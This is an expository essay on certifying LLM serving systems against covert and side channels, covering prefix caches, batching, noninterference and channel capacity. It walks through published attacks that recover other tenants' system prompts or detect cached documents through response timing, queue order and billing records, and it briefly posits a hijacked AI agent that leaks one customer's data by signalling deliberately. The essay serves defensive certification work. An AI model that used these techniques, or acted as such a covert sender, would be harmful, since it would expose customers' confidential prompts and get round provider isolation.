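# Certifying the absence of covert channels in AI serving systems

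## How AI serving works and what a covert channel in it is

AI serving means running a trained model for customers. A provider's machines receive requests, compute answers on graphics processors (GPUs) and send them back. GPUs are expensive, and a single request leaves most of a GPU idle, so providers run requests from many customers on the same machines. Each customer account is a tenant of the shared system. No tenant should learn what another sends, but requests that share a machine affect each other's speed, and any tenant can time its own answers. A covert channel, in the broad sense, is a path that carries information in violation of the security policy through something that nobody built for communication, such as the time an answer takes.

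A certifier is the person who must sign a statement that a system has no covert channels, or that any it has carry less information than some limit. Most covert channels between customers run through parts of the system that the customers share, so this section describes those parts first.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a customer's program sends a prompt of 3,000 tokens, mostly fixed instructions, with a short question at the end. A router picks the machine that will process it. OpenAI's router bases this choice on how busy each machine is and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens, according to the company's prompt-caching guide. Prompts with the same opening so tend to go to the same machine, which may have saved work from earlier requests that it can reuse. Sharing machines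 among customers lets the provider buy capacity for the total load instead of for every customer's peak.

CPUs on the chosen machine do the first work on a request. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, this involves several processes. According to the guide *Optimization and Tuning*, there is at least one process that receives requests and turns text into tokens, one that runs the scheduler, and one per GPU. These processes compete for time on the same CPUs, which all users share and which later turn output tokens back into text.

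The request then joins a waiting queue. In the first stage of processing, prefill, the model runs over all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, with a pass through the whole model for each. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic limits decode, because the GPU must fetch all the model's weights to compute a single token. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Mistral-7B, a small open model, the main matrix operations took nearly as long for one decode token as for 128 prefill tokens. An engine that decodes many requests together fetches the weights once for all of them, and in the same measurements decode throughput grew almost in proportion to batch size. This gain is probably the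 strongest economic reason to put different customers' requests in the same batch.

Decoding also needs memory. For every earlier token the model consults stored tensors called keys and values, and the engine keeps these in the KV cache so that it need not compute them again at each pass. They are bulky. By the formula of Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, a block of 16 tokens takes, in each layer of the model,

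2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

With 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, this comes to 64 KiB, so a model with 32 layers needs 2 MiB per block and about 376 MiB for the 3,000-token prompt. All requests draw their blocks from one pool. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced this scheme, which is modeled on memory paging in operating systems, and reported two to four times the throughput of earlier engines because far less memory sat unused. Because the pool is shared, customers compete for blocks. When it runs out, vLLM can interrupt a request, give its blocks to other requests and recompute their contents later.

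The engine works in steps. In each step, the scheduler selects requests, the GPU runs the model once over all of them, and the engine returns the new tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten engines and found that all of them work in steps, with a token budget that limits how much each step may process. Where the default budget is a fixed number, it is between 768 and 16,384 tokens. The schedulers are work-conserving, meaning they never idle while requests wait, and by default they admit requests in order of arrival.

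Take vLLM's budget of 2,048 tokens on an L40S GPU, with 48 requests already decoding. Those 48 go first and use one token each. The new prompt gets the remaining 2,000, and its last 1,000 tokens wait for the next step. Engines cut long prompts into chunks like this because an uncut one can freeze everyone else's output; Agrawal and colleagues recorded stalls of several seconds in an earlier vLLM. Chunking limits the influence of one customer's prompt on another's output without removing it, since the length of a step still depends on everything in it. (Some engines also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The number of tokens per step then varies with the text itself.)

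The prefix cache saves even more work. When a request ends, its KV blocks can stay in memory, and a later prompt that starts with the same tokens can reuse them. The match must begin at the first token because, as *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains, a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine hashes each full block of tokens together with the previous block's hash, so changing one word also changes every later hash. The engine then reuses the longest unbroken run of matching blocks. If another request has left 64 matching blocks in memory, the engine skips 1,024 of the 3,000 tokens and processes the other 1,976 in one step instead of two. This is a cache hit. If no block matches, there is a cache miss, and the engine computes everything. When the engine needs memory, it evicts the least recently used blocks first.

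Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. OpenAI charges a tenth of the ordinary price for tokens read from the cache on most of its recent models, and a twentieth on some. It charges 25% more than the ordinary price for tokens written to the cache. At the one-tenth rate, one write and nine reads of the same prefix cost 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, compared with ten times for ten uncached requests.

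Operators choose how widely to share these entries. OpenAI does not share them across organizations. Neither does Anthropic, which on its own platform also separates the workspaces within an organization. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, entries are separated only by organization. vLLM offers a cache salt, a value included in the hash of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. Without a salt, any request can reuse any other's blocks.

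Finally, the machine sends out the answer, usually token by token. The time to first token is mostly queueing and prefill, and the gaps between later tokens are mostly decode time. Requests that finish prefill in the same step get their first tokens together, whoever sent them. The answer comes with a usage record, which lists the number of cached tokens because they cost the customer less.

### The confinement problem

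Computer scientists worried about such leaks long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Access rules can keep the service away from everything else the customer owns, but the service may still pass the confidential data to its own author. Unlike a wrong result, a leak gives the customer no sign that it has happened. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

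Lampson gives several examples of how a service can leak information. It can write a file for its owner or send a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill. It can open and close a file that the owner's program also tries to open, so that "busy" means one and "free" means zero. Or it can vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, which a program running alongside can detect as a change in the machine's performance. Noise doesn't prevent this last method from working. Lampson observed that as long as the effect is not zero, information theory supplies an encoding that gets the message through reliably, though the rate may be very low.

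He sorted the examples into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which he described as "not intended for information transfer at all". The term's meaning later changed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US government's evaluation criteria known as the Orange Book, defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the security policy. It divides covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process changes its use of a resource to alter the response time that another process observes. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as carrying information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

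A prefix cache can create a storage channel or a timing channel. A tenant can read the count of cached tokens in its usage record and learn that somebody else sent the same text. This is a storage channel, and it needs no clock. The tenant can also learn this by timing the first token, which is a timing channel. If the provider deletes the count, it closes the storage channel but not the timing channel.

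The guideline's wording assumes a sender that wants to communicate, but a customer whose prompt sits in a shared cache doesn't. Observable effects that reveal secret data by accident are side channels, while a covert channel, in the strict sense, requires a cooperating sender. Both can run through the same cache or queue, and anyone who certifies an AI service has to deal with both. The difference matters when estimating damage, because a victim reveals only what its ordinary behavior exposes, while a cooperating sender can choose its signals, repeat them and correct for errors.

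Lampson's remedy was to confine every program that the service calls except the supervisor, which today would be the operating system. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it must be trusted to block every channel, which requires a complete list of them. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking a channel could mean slowing a program down or generating unnecessary disk accesses. Because this may be very inefficient, he suggested instead limiting the channel's capacity, the rate at which it can carry information, for customers who can accept some leakage. Fifty years later, a certifier still faces both difficulties, since the list of channels may be incomplete and blocking them may be inefficient.

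### Why permissions and encryption do not help

Access control decides which program may read or write which object. A tenant that probes a prefix cache breaks no such rule. It supplies the whole text itself, and the engine reuses the same tensors it would otherwise have computed from that text. The tenant reads nobody else's data, but it gets the correct answer sooner, which reveals that the prefix was already cached. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, so there is often no bug to fix.

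Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, when it was sent or, without padding, its approximate length. A streamed answer consists of many small messages, each with a time and a size. Encrypting the cache also does not hide cache hits from other tenants. OpenAI may store KV tensors in encrypted form, but a hit on an encrypted entry still skips the prefill and shows up in the usage record.

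### Four observers

Whether something counts as a leak depends on who is watching.

Another tenant sees only its own requests, but in detail. Sun and Xiao list the time, content and usage fields of each piece of output, along with status codes, headers and billing records. The tenant also sees when its requests are refused. Anthropic, for example, does not count cache hits against a customer's rate limit, so the point at which requests start to fail depends partly on what was in the cache. Yan and Zhang assume that a tenant can also open several accounts, time its requests carefully and flood the cache to push out other entries. A tenant cannot read other customers' prompts or the stored tensors.

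Tenants are hard to define because a provider tells its customers apart by account, but resellers and applications often serve many people through one account. Salting the cache per account does not separate those people from each other. They need a boundary around each trust domain, the group of users who are allowed to learn about each other's requests, and often only the reseller knows where that boundary lies.

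Someone watching the network, at an internet provider or on the same office Wi-Fi, doesn't need an account. Unlike a tenant, this observer sees the addresses at both ends of the victim's traffic and the size, direction and time of every encrypted packet. They can't read the text, and they can detect the cache and the queue only through their effects on timing. Even perfect separation between tenants would not change what this observer can see.

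The machine's operator normally sees everything, including prompts and answers. In Lampson's terms, the operator is the supervisor, which the customer has to trust. A trusted execution environment is hardware that shields running code and data from the operator and provides attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The operator can then no longer see the plaintext data, but still schedules the work, owns the memory and the power supply, and can measure all of them. Yan and Zhang, like most researchers who study leaks between tenants, assume an honest operating system and exclude hardware channels, so a defense that works under their assumptions gives no assurance against the operator.

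The last observer is a receiver with an accomplice inside. This sender might be a tampered library in the serving software, or an AI agent that handles one customer's documents but has come under someone else's influence. The receiver may be in any of the other three positions and sees no more than those observers do, but the sender is now signaling deliberately. A cache salt blocks one route, in which the sender submits one of two agreed texts and the receiver checks which is cached. The sender can still signal a one by submitting long prompts and a zero by submitting none, and the receiver can read each bit by checking whether its own requests slow down, much as in Lampson's last example. Sun and Xiao say that per-account salting prevents all leakage only if the victim meets certain conditions. One is that the length and timing of later requests do not depend on the secret content, a condition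 that a cooperating sender deliberately violates.

The certifier first states the claim, which specifies the secrets to protect, the observers to consider, and how much leakage, if any, is acceptable. The strictest version, noninterference, allows none. The certifier then searches for channels that could violate the claim, chooses fixes and assesses their overhead, tests what remains, proves what testing cannot settle, and finally words the certificate.

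## Stating what must not leak, to whom and how much

Nobody can test a certificate that reads only "no covert channels", because it does not specify which information the system protects or which effects count as a leak. The usual way to specify both is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

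### Noninterference

The definition treats a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands. An output function gives what each user sees in each state. Take any sequence of commands from all users and run it. Then delete every command of group G from the sequence and run the rest from the same initial state. G is noninterfering with user u if, for every possible sequence,

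output to u after the full sequence = output to u after the sequence without G's commands.

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that doesn't exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with user u, then u will always get the answer that the file doesn't exist, whatever other users have done with it.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the comparison as an experiment in which the observer performs an action, looks at the output and tries to work out which of the two histories came before. The definition includes no mechanism for keeping secrets. Rushby counts this as an advantage over access-control rules, which offer no guidance once their mechanism proves inadequate. With a shared prefix cache, what a tenant sees depends on other tenants' requests, so the system fails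 noninterference. It would also fail if the leak ran through a part of the engine the certifier had never examined.

Taken literally, though, this definition is too strict for a shared AI service. If the output function includes each token's arrival time, deleting the victim's requests changes what other users see even if the engine caches nothing, because the engine's steps get shorter and their tokens arrive sooner. To meet the definition, a provider would have to hide the load, for instance by reserving a fixed share of each machine for each tenant, and would lose much of what it gains from sharing. Few customers need that. A law firm may not mind if others can tell that somebody is using the service at three in the afternoon, but it does mind if they can tell which contract it pasted in.

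A weaker property, nonleakage, fits this better. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, compares eleven systems with machine-checked proofs and finds four different kinds of specification that are all called noninterference. The original kind hides actions, by comparing two histories that start from the same state. Nonleakage compares runs of the same history from two states that differ only in secret data. It can protect the contents of a program's memory and leave public how much memory the program uses. The proof for the SFSCQ file system, for example, hides the contents of other users' files but not their existence or length. A customer who reads "noninterference" on a certificate therefore has to ask which kind it is.

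### Comparing two worlds

Sun and Xiao's definition of security for AI serving resembles nonleakage. The provider's system is secure if the attacker cannot tell two worlds apart. In the hit world, the victim sends a secret text. In the miss world, an equally long random text that nobody else uses replaces every occurrence of the secret. Everything else stays the same, including the number of requests. If the attacker sends the secret text as a probe, it gets a cache hit in the hit world and a miss in the miss world.

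The full version replaces every text that the victim shares with other accounts and compares views. A view is the joint record of everything the attacker's accounts observe about all their requests over one cache epoch, from response times to bills. An epoch lasts until nothing sent in it can still be in the cache. A system is (β, ε)-secure if the total variation distance between the views in the two worlds is at most ε for every workload, every victim that meets certain conditions, and every set of other accounts within the rate budget β.

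Total variation distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two worlds. At 0, the views have identical distributions, and at 1, a single observation reveals which world it came from. Suppose an observer can learn only whether its request took two steps or three, and the request takes two steps in 90% of runs when the text is cached but in 20% when it isn't. The distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The allowed leakage ε is the largest distance the claim permits.

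Suppose the observer answers "cached" whenever it counts two steps. This rule's one-shot advantage is the probability that the observer answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability that it does so when the text isn't, which is again 0.7. No rule can do better, because the best rule's advantage always equals the distance. If both worlds are equally likely, the observer guesses right with probability (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%. Sun and Xiao use "one-shot advantage" for the case where a single shared text differs between the worlds, with one probe per secret.

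The rate budget β is the total of the provider's rate limits over all the attacker's accounts. In any interval of t seconds, these accounts together may send at most b + rt requests, where b is a burst allowance and r is a steady rate. A similar formula limits input tokens, and another number limits how many requests can be in flight at once. With b = 100 and r = 1, the attacker can send up to 160 requests in a minute. A claim for this budget doesn't cover an attacker who opens ten times as many accounts, and a provider that raises its limits has to check the claim again. The definition doesn't assume that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. A defense that hides a hit only from the account whose request caused it fails, because the attacker can watch from a different account.

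"Every workload" includes an otherwise idle machine. Even a busy provider has quiet periods, and an attacker can wait for one as long as the text stays in the cache. Measurements under heavy traffic therefore show how practical an attack is, but they aren't enough to support a claim about every workload.

ε applies to a single epoch. A system that reveals the answer with certainty in one epoch out of a hundred, and reveals nothing in the others, satisfies ε = 0.01. If the victim sends the same text in a hundred epochs and the failures are independent, the attacker learns the answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. A customer whose application sends the same confidential instructions all year therefore needs a much smaller ε than one who sends a document once.

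### What the victim has to do

The definition protects only victims that meet three conditions. The attacker must not be using the victim's account. The victim must fix the length of its outputs and their stopping conditions. The length, settings and timing of the victim's later requests may depend on the timing and length of earlier answers, but not on their content.

Without these conditions, a victim can leak its secret even if the caches are perfectly isolated. Suppose an insurer asks a model whether a claim looks fraudulent, and the model answers "no" in one token but adds a 400-token explanation to "yes". While the model writes the explanation, the request takes up room in every step, so other tenants' tokens arrive slightly later. A salt doesn't prevent this because no cache is involved. An AI agent's later behavior can also leak what it has read. For example, an agent that looks up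 every company named in a document sends more requests for some documents than for others.

Per-account salts are enough for a victim that meets these conditions, but the conditions are demanding. A customer can fix the output length by setting a token limit and telling the engine to ignore the model's end marker. That is reasonable for a job that sorts documents into categories, but it makes little sense for chat, where the model would keep writing after finishing its answer. So I think a certifier who uses this definition must tell ordinary chat customers that the guarantee doesn't cover what the length of their answers reveals.

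A cooperating sender that controls its own output falls outside a timing guarantee of this kind altogether.

The theorems also assume that the duration of a model's step depends only on how many tokens and sequences it contains and how long their contexts are, plus noise unrelated to cached content. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens to different parts of the network according to their content, so a certifier would need a separate argument for them.

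### From ε to the chance of a correct guess

Customers will want to know what an ε of 0.01 means for their secret. Sun and Xiao prove a bound for the case where the secret is one of several equally long candidates that the attacker already knows. The candidates may differ only in at most d segments, which lie at the same positions and line up with the cache's blocks. If the one-shot advantage is at most ε for each segment, the attacker's views under any two candidates are at most

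T = 2dε

apart. To see why, change one candidate into another a segment at a time. First replace the old segment with fresh random tokens, then replace those with the new segment. Each replacement moves the view by at most ε, and there are at most 2d of them. If the likeliest candidate has probability m before the attack, the attacker then guesses the secret with probability at most

m + (1 − m)T.

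If a form letter contains one of four equally likely diagnoses, and the four versions differ in only one segment, then m = 0.25 and d = 1, and ε = 0.01 gives T = 0.02. The attacker's chance of guessing the diagnosis rises from 25% to at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 26.5%. If the versions differed in ten segments, T would be 0.2 and the limit 40%. The stronger (β, ε)-security, which covers all the shared texts at once, gives T = 2ε however many segments there are, so the limit would stay at 26.5%.

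The bound is much less reassuring for secrets that are hard to guess. With a million equally likely candidates, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but the bound with d = 1 only guarantees a success rate below about 2%, twenty thousand times higher. This is an upper limit, and an actual attacker may succeed far less often. Still, an ε small enough to protect a diagnosis may be too large to protect an access code.

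The bound also requires that the provider's system read content only through cache lookups. Content filters violate this requirement, as do routing by a hash of the content and semantic caches, which reuse answers to questions with similar meanings. OpenAI's guide describes hash-based routing of this kind, so a certifier could not simply apply the bound there. The bound concerns membership, meaning whether the cache contains a text that the attacker can already write down. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is harder and takes many probes while the victim's blocks stay in the cache.

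### Capacity, for a sender that cooperates

When the sender cooperates, the important quantity is how much it can send over time. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) measures this by treating the whole machine as a noisy communication channel. A trial ends each time the observer gets an output. The channel's input is everything the sender has done since the previous output, and the activity of all other users is noise. Mutual information is the average number of bits the output reveals about the input per trial, and it depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying those frequencies. Capacity is the relevant measure because a malicious program would choose the frequencies that leak the most.

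Millen illustrates this with a machine that stores a single bit. Any user's command flips the bit, and everyone can read it. The sender flips it or leaves it alone, but another user may have flipped it too, in which case the observer reads the wrong value. If this happens with probability e, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With 1% errors, H(0.01) = 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808, so C is about 0.92 bits per use. The following table gives the capacity for other error rates e, and the one-shot advantage, 1 − 2e, of an observer who assumes what it reads is correct. The last column shows how long it takes to send a 128-bit encryption key at full capacity with one use per second. A real code would take somewhat longer.

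| Error rate | One-shot advantage | Capacity, bits per use | Time for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2.3 minutes |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 4 minutes |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 73 minutes |
| 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 21 days |

At a 50% error rate the capacity is zero, but the machine still violates noninterference, because deleting the sender's command changes the bit that the observer reads. Millen proves that noninterference implies zero information flow if the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's, and uses the machine to show that the converse is false. He calls noninterference pessimistic because it allows for an observer who knows or controls what all the other users do. Such an observer could work out whether the other user had flipped the bit, which would raise the capacity from zero to one bit per use. In AI serving, honest traffic is often the main source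 of noise, so a capacity that a certifier measured at a busy hour may be far too low for a quiet night, or for an attacker who supplies part of the traffic.

The Orange Book's guidance states its thresholds in bits per second, so bits per use also have to be converted to that unit. The conversion depends on how often the observer looks. If it looks rarely, each look may reveal nearly a full bit, but the rate per second is small. Each look reveals little if the observer looks too often, because the sender usually hasn't had time to act between looks.

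### Choosing the measure

Advantage is the right measure when the sender doesn't cooperate and leaking a single fact would do the damage. Someone who wants to know whether a rival has pasted a particular merger agreement into a prompt needs only one bit. Even a limit of one bit per day would allow that leak. Sun and Xiao make the same objection to an older defense against timing channels, which limits the number of bits leaked over a whole run. They write that such a limit "says nothing about one bit."

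Capacity is the right measure when a cooperating sender has a long message and plenty of time. An advantage of only 0.01 per use is enough to send a key in three weeks, as the last row of the table shows. A claim that covers both an ordinary victim and a planted program needs to state both the capacity and the advantage.

Advantage also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, and the difference matters to an attacker. Suppose one rule flags 90% of cached texts and no uncached ones, while a second flags 99% of cached texts and 9% of uncached ones. Both have an advantage of 0.90. But if only one candidate in a thousand is cached, about 1% of the texts flagged by the second rule are cached, compared with all of those flagged by the first. A certifier who reports a measured advantage should also report both error rates.

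### How a true claim can miss the leak

A correct proof covers only the observers and outputs included in its definition. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function captures everything the system sends its users, and they leave out whatever users learn by other routes. Their guarantee therefore depends on the list of outputs being complete.

A security definition can leave out an observer. The two-world definition compares what other accounts see, so it gives no protection between people who share an account. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found relays, services that pass requests on to AI providers, that merge their clients' identities in production. A provider could honestly certify that no account learns anything about another account's texts, and two competitors who buy access through the same relay could still read each other's cache hits. The claim also wouldn't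 cover an observer on the network, who needs no account. Verified operating systems have similar gaps. According to Nelson and colleagues, the noninterference proof for the CertiKOS kernel covers processes that already exist, but not what a process passes on to a new one it creates.

The specification can also omit an output. A provider might delay every cache hit until it takes as long as a miss, and prove that response times no longer depend on the cache. If the bill still shows a discount for cached tokens, the attacker can use it to tell hits from misses. Refusals are outputs too. If a filter rejects suspicious requests only when they would have hit the cache, each rejection reveals that the text was cached.

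A subtler mistake is to consider only the probe's latency. Sun and Xiao collected the threat models of twelve defenses for language-model caches and found that all of them evaluate the leak through the probe's own response. One of these, a cache-partitioning design by Pang and colleagues, requires that the latency an attacker observes be independent of the victim's cache, but in their evaluation they recorded only the time to first token of the attacker's prompts. Even if the provider delays the response to a cache hit, the hit still saves work, so requests queued behind the probe start earlier. Sun and Xiao's attack exploits this. Other data may also stay in the cache longer, and the GPU may run later steps faster after a short idle period. Sun and Xiao don't claim that this list is complete, but their definition covers everything the attacker's accounts observe, whichever part of the system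 causes it.

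## Finding leaks between customers in caches, queues and batches

After stating a claim about everything a tenant can observe, a certifier still has to find out what in a real engine depends on other tenants' texts. The prefix cache is the obvious place to start because it is designed to make some requests faster than others.

### What a cache hit reveals

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate how much time one cached token saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process a token, and an A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion per second. A token that isn't cached therefore takes at least

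14 × 10⁹ ÷ (312 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.045 ms.

For a cached token, the GPU only has to load the keys and values from memory. Loading these 512 KiB takes about 0.00035 ms at 1.5 terabytes per second, so a hit saves nearly all of the 0.045 ms. That saving is too small to detect in a single response over an ordinary network, but a cached prefix of 1,000 tokens saves 45 ms, and about ten times as much on a 70-billion-parameter model.

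A tenant who already has the full text, say a draft contract, can send it once and see whether the answer starts early. If the cache matches token by token, like that of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, an attacker can also recover an unknown text. Because matches start at the first token, the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt then takes at most 320,000 guesses, compared with up to 32,000¹⁰ if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once. vLLM reuses only full blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to get all 16 right before seeing any effect.

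Song and colleagues tried the token-by-token attack on their own chatbot, which ran on SGLang over a local network. The attacker tried to recover the chatbot's system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Using the chatbot as an ordinary user made it send this prompt to SGLang, which cached it. The attacker could also send guesses directly to SGLang. With one measurement per token, the attacker recognized 88% of cached tokens but also mistook 10% of uncached tokens for cached ones. With a majority vote over ten measurements per token, these rates were 99% and 0.3%.

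A language model trained on public system prompts generated the guesses. Over 200 secret prompts, the attacker needed an average of 5.57 guesses for each token it recovered. Each guess took 20 requests, ten with the candidate and ten with a comparison text known to be uncached, so each recovered token required about 111 requests. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 89%, but that doesn't mean the attacker recovered 89% of the prompts. It stopped working on a prompt at the first token it couldn't guess in 80 attempts. On the half of the prompts where it did best, it recovered 11.6 tokens on average, often less than a sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

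The guessing model caused most of these failures, since the timing test rarely went wrong. The number of recovered tokens is therefore a poor measure of the leak, because someone with a better guessing model would recover more text through the same channel.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that needs no timing measurements because it relies only on the order in which responses come back. At the time, SGLang by default served the waiting requests with the longest cached prefix first. The attacker surrounds its guesses with filler requests whose text is already cached. A correct guess matches as many cached tokens as the fillers do and keeps its place among them, while wrong guesses match one token fewer and drop to the back of the queue.

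Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with one A100. With no prior knowledge, the attacker completely recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions, using an average of 172 guesses per token and 2,183 per prompt. It did much worse on 180 prompts from an online marketplace, which contained emojis, typos and odd layouts. It completely recovered only 56 of these, and the reported success rate of 87% also counts partial recoveries. The guess counts exclude filler requests, so the attacker sent more requests than they indicate.

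The attack takes fewer guesses, and does more damage, when the attacker knows part of the prompt. Many applications put each user's entries into a fixed template, which other users may know. For one fitness template, Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 guesses. With such knowledge, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses each, and a few rare words accounted for most of the guesses. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

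PromptPeek works only if the victim's tensors stay in memory long enough, the attacker can tell whether a request reused them, and the attacker is allowed to send many requests with settings it chooses. It recovered shorter texts when more than about 200 simulated users each sent 40 requests every three hours, or when the GPU had less than 70 GB of memory, because new requests then evicted the victim's prompt sooner. Wu and colleagues did not test a public service, where the attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

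A scheduler that favors cached requests also affects the order of responses. SGLang now admits requests in order of arrival by default, like the other engines that Sun and Xiao surveyed. This removes PromptPeek's signal but not the timing difference. A certificate that relies on this default should record the setting, since an operator can change it.

Timing attacks also work between users who share an account. Song and colleagues built a document-summary application on DeepSeek's commercial service and sent all users' files through a single API key, as such applications typically do. The attacker, a user of the application, checked whether someone else had submitted a particular document by uploading the same document and timing the response. With one probe per document, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, the attacker flagged 89% of the documents that the victim had submitted and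 5% of the others, a one-shot advantage of 0.84. The attacker already knew what the documents contained and learned only that someone else was working with them.

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is close enough in meaning. A hit takes milliseconds while a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart, and may also receive the answer to somebody else's question. It is harder to tell exactly what matched. Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with requests about patients' treatment plans. One probe detected 81.4% of the requests that combined a particular name with a particular illness, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%.

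The average false-positive rates were 4.5% and 5.6%, but these averages include questions on unrelated subjects. When the victim had asked about the same person but a different illness, the attacker got a false match 11.6% of the time with one probe and 15.2% with five. A hit is therefore better evidence that someone asked about Alice's health than that Alice has heart disease.

### Where the saved time goes

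In most of these attacks, the attacker times the response to its own guess. Delaying the response to a cache hit would hide that signal, but a work-conserving scheduler still starts the requests queued behind the hit early. Sun and Xiao measured how much earlier those requests start.

When a serving engine skips *h* tokens of prefill, every later token in the queue moves *h* positions forward, and this lead lasts until the engine runs out of work. Each later request gains the full saving rather than a share of it, just as everyone in line at a counter is served ten minutes sooner if the first customer needs ten minutes less than expected.

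Sun and Xiao demonstrated this on an otherwise idle vLLM engine running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an L40S GPU. They sent a probe followed by 16 other requests. When the probe's first 1,024 tokens were cached, all 16 requests finished 68 to 69 ms earlier. None of the 16 contained the secret text, so the attacker could send them from other accounts.

Because the engine works in steps, a tiny saving in computation can make requests finish much earlier. At the rate just given, a 16-token hit saves about 1 ms of computation. A request gets its first output token only at the end of the step in which its prefill finishes. If the queued requests exactly fill the steps when the probe hits, then a miss adds 16 tokens that push the last 16 tokens of the next request into the following step. There they displace 16 tokens of the request after that, and so on down the queue, so every request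 finishes one step later. In a test with requests aligned in this way, seven of the eight queued requests finished 156 to 162 ms earlier after a hit. The eighth finished only about 30 ms earlier, presumably because its leftover tokens ran in a short step of their own.

In this aligned test, an attacker that used the probe's own time to first token had an advantage of 0.07, hardly better than guessing. An attacker that used the queued requests had an advantage of 0.987. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, the two figures were 0.16 and 0.980. The system had no defenses, yet a provider that tested only the probe's timing would have found almost no leak.

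On SGLang, cache hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens also moved later requests forward by 9 to 389 ms, which gave advantages between 0.957 and 0.983. On vLLM, hits also sped up requests that were already producing output. Sixteen such requests delivered their next six tokens 8 to 279 ms sooner when the probe hit the cache, so an attacker can detect the hit without having a request queued behind the probe.

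### Other customers' traffic

On a busy engine, other customers' requests delay everything by unpredictable amounts, so the attacker can learn little from absolute times. Sun and Xiao count steps instead. Because first tokens come out step by step, the attacker can send a group of short requests around the probe, see where one step ended and the next began, and work out whether the probe took up its full length in the queue. A delay that affects the whole group does not change this pattern.

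The method works best if no other customer's request enters the queue during the brief window around the probe. If such requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, a window of *w* seconds stays clear with probability

e^(−λw).

At 2.27 requests per second, a 0.1-second window contains no other requests about 80% of the time. When another request arrives in the window, it is often the wrong length to affect the count, so the attack succeeds more often than this formula alone predicts.

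To imitate real traffic, Sun and Xiao replayed a public 2023 record of conversations with language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. At up to half of the engine's capacity, one probe detected secrets of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with advantages between 0.98 and 1.00. At a quarter and half of capacity, the probe's own timing was of little use for medium-length secrets, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for 1,024 tokens. In one run, a hit changed the median time by at most 16 ms, while the standard deviation of the times was 43 to 91 ms. Ordinary load can therefore hide this direct signal while leaving the indirect one readable.

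These figures come from the second and third runs. In the first, the advantage for 256-token secrets was as low as 0.50 because of a flaw in how the attack arranged its requests. Sun and Xiao corrected the flaw, settled the design before collecting new data, then repeated the experiment with every parameter frozen, so the good results are unlikely to come from tuning the attack to the data. The attack achieved similar advantages with traffic from a second public record, and also against a small mixture-of-experts model.

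An attacker who tests many candidate texts also needs few false alarms. In an analysis made after the runs, the attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials where the text was cached and in 1 of 782 where it wasn't. This puts the false-positive rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. At that bound, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in a hundred is cached, but only at least 14% of the time if one in a thousand is. The attacker can't check an answer by probing again, because the first probe leaves the text in the cache. The attack therefore suits someone with a specific suspicion better than someone searching through thousands of documents.

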